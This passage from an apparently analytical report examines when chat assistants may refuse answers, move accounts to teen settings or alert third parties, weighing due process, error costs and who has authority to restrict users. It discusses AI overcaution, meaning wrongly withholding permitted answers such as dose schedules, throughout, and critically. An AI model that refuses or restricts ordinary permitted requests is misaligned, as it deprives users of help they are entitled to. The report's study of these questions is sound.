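| Refused or partial answer | Say that something is missing and which remark prompted this, unless the explanation would help someone obtain a method of suicide | A second model decides afresh, within seconds | The current conversation |
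| Account moved to teen settings | An email naming the kinds of evidence used | Proof of age, or a person for anyone who cannot or will not send a selfie | A few weeks, unless newer evidence supports the prediction |
| Alert to a third party | Tell the user what the alert says, before it goes out if that is safe | A trained person checks first, and can send a correction later | One alert for one danger, with no continuing reports |

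Xu and colleagues propose similar limits. An assistant should infer only what its reply requires, and its assessment should expire. Users should be able to dispute the assessment and change how the conversation proceeds. The response should be proportionate to the danger, and reversible where possible. Reversibility is also a good guide to when a check should happen. A second model can restore a withheld dose schedule a minute later, but an alert to a father can't be undone once he has read it, so it should be checked before it is sent. Delay is also most dangerous with alerts, so someone has to be available to check them at any hour.

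OpenAI's age prediction comes close to the third row because it includes an email and an appeal. It mainly lacks a route for people who cannot verify their age, and the *Mathews* factors can obscure how much this matters. They count the burden a safeguard places on the institution, but when the company asks for a selfie, much of the burden falls on the user, who must submit an image of her face to correct someone else's mistake.

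Wrongly restricted answers add up to a large loss, which is easy to overlook because each one matters little. On the earlier figures, a single check applied to 800 million weekly users would wrongly flag about eight million of them. If each loses an answer worth 50p, the total loss is £4 million a week. A review button that corrected a quarter of these mistakes would save users £52 million a year, even though the average benefit to each wrongly restricted user, about 12p, hardly seems worth designing a procedure for.

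The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in "Technological Due Process" (2008) that when one person's challenge exposes a fault in government software, the correction helps everyone whose case the software handles later. A court that weighs the cost of the challenge against the benefit to that one person will therefore undervalue the challenge.

Averages also hide the worst cases. If one wrongly restricted user in 100,000 stops her tablets suddenly and becomes seriously ill, that is 80 people a week. In the other direction, the illustrative check misses about 120,000 people a week who have the condition, and a second model that restores answers will sometimes restore one to someone in danger. A developer that counted only one kind of error could justify almost any setting.

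A company could adopt every safeguard in the table and still lack the authority to restrict its users. If your neighbour set up a panel to decide whether you may drink wine, you could ignore its verdict because nobody gave him that job. This would be true even if he gave you notice, let you bring a lawyer, published his reasons and offered an appeal. Juries and surgeons, by contrast, act under laws that somebody else made. Lazar's question about who holds power is therefore separate from his question about how they use it, and good procedure is an answer only to the second.

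In *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, Dutta Roy (2026) asks who is entitled to choose the values a chatbot serves, how they should choose them, and how they will answer for their mistakes. Dutta Roy, who works on AI at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, proposes an independent council that would include clinicians, ethicists, youth advocates and people who have used such services. The council would oversee audits of cases where a chatbot failed to escalate a crisis, publish reports, and have the power to delay a product's launch. Dutta Roy admits that global platforms lack institutions through which users could help make the rules. Legislation can supply some of the missing authority. California's law on companion chatbots requires a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services, so an operator that refers them is not acting purely on its own initiative,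 but the law does not say that the operator may withhold a dose schedule.

Consent is a more direct source of authority. Clicking "accept" on a company's terms is weak evidence of consent, since, as Estlund notes, nobody can consent unintentionally. But a user could consent deliberately. A man whose depression returns every winter could instruct the assistant in June not to discuss doses with him if he mentions suicide, and to make him wait a day before changing the instruction. This would give the assistant authority over him, much as an advance decision lets a patient refuse future treatment. On Cholbi's view, consenting to an interference removes the objection that it is paternalistic. The man might be well in January and resent the wait, but he chose to run that risk. His instruction would not give the assistant authority over anyone else.

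### Failing clinics and correctable assistants

It seems unfair to measure chat assistants against safeguards that hospitals and councils often fail to provide. So far this report has compared the assistant with a surgeon who came back at ten o'clock with a drawing, but few real patients get that kind of help. Residents can wait months for an assessor, written assessments are often perfunctory, and JW's case took two years.

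Assistants also have advantages. A developer can record every restriction, rerun a conversation with one remark removed, and test a change on a million old cases before releasing it. Halving the share of other users whom the illustrative check wrongly flags, from 1% to 0.5%, would spare about four million people each week. No training course for surgeons could prevent as many errors, and no surgeon could be certain of following revised guidance exactly with the next patient.

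The same control can also raise the rate. Doubling it to 2% would add about eight million mistaken flags a week, and this could happen overnight. Citron described how programmers incorrectly translated hundreds of Colorado's welfare rules into code, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions about food stamps, Medicaid and other support. The programmers had in effect changed the rules without the public notice and debate that a rule change normally requires. She recommended systematic testing and an audit trail showing which rules had produced a decision. A careless doctor harms the patients on one ward, and the doctor on the next ward may do better, but an error in a widely used assistant reaches everyone it applies to, and they may have no alternative.

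Still, assistants might well become more accurate than clinics, but accuracy alone would not make them more than advisers. If a developer showed that its model assessed capacity better than most surgeons, a hospital would be foolish not to consult it. The model's role would then be like that of the psychiatrist Mrs Kerr's surgeon consulted, who only advised him.

Popularity does not give an assistant the right to make these judgments either. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define the legitimacy of automated decisions by what entitles those in control to make them, and complain that theorists often confuse this with public acceptance. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes legitimacy as a description from legitimacy as a standard. Dutta Roy cites a survey in which 92.7% of young people who had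 used AI for mental health advice found it helpful, but their approval has no bearing on who should decide when to withhold that advice.

Being able to log everything also does not make a developer answerable for it. Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if members of the public can tell whether those who hold it are using it properly, which requires explanations they can follow. The developer's logs could provide material for those explanations, but as long as only its own staff can read them, they improve the product without giving outsiders a way to judge it.

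A clinic's failures don't give a chat assistant any authority. A surgeon who skips the assessment loses his legal protection, however good his hospital's written policy is. If findings of incapacity are as careless as their critics say, then fewer doctors are entitled to act on them than we supposed.
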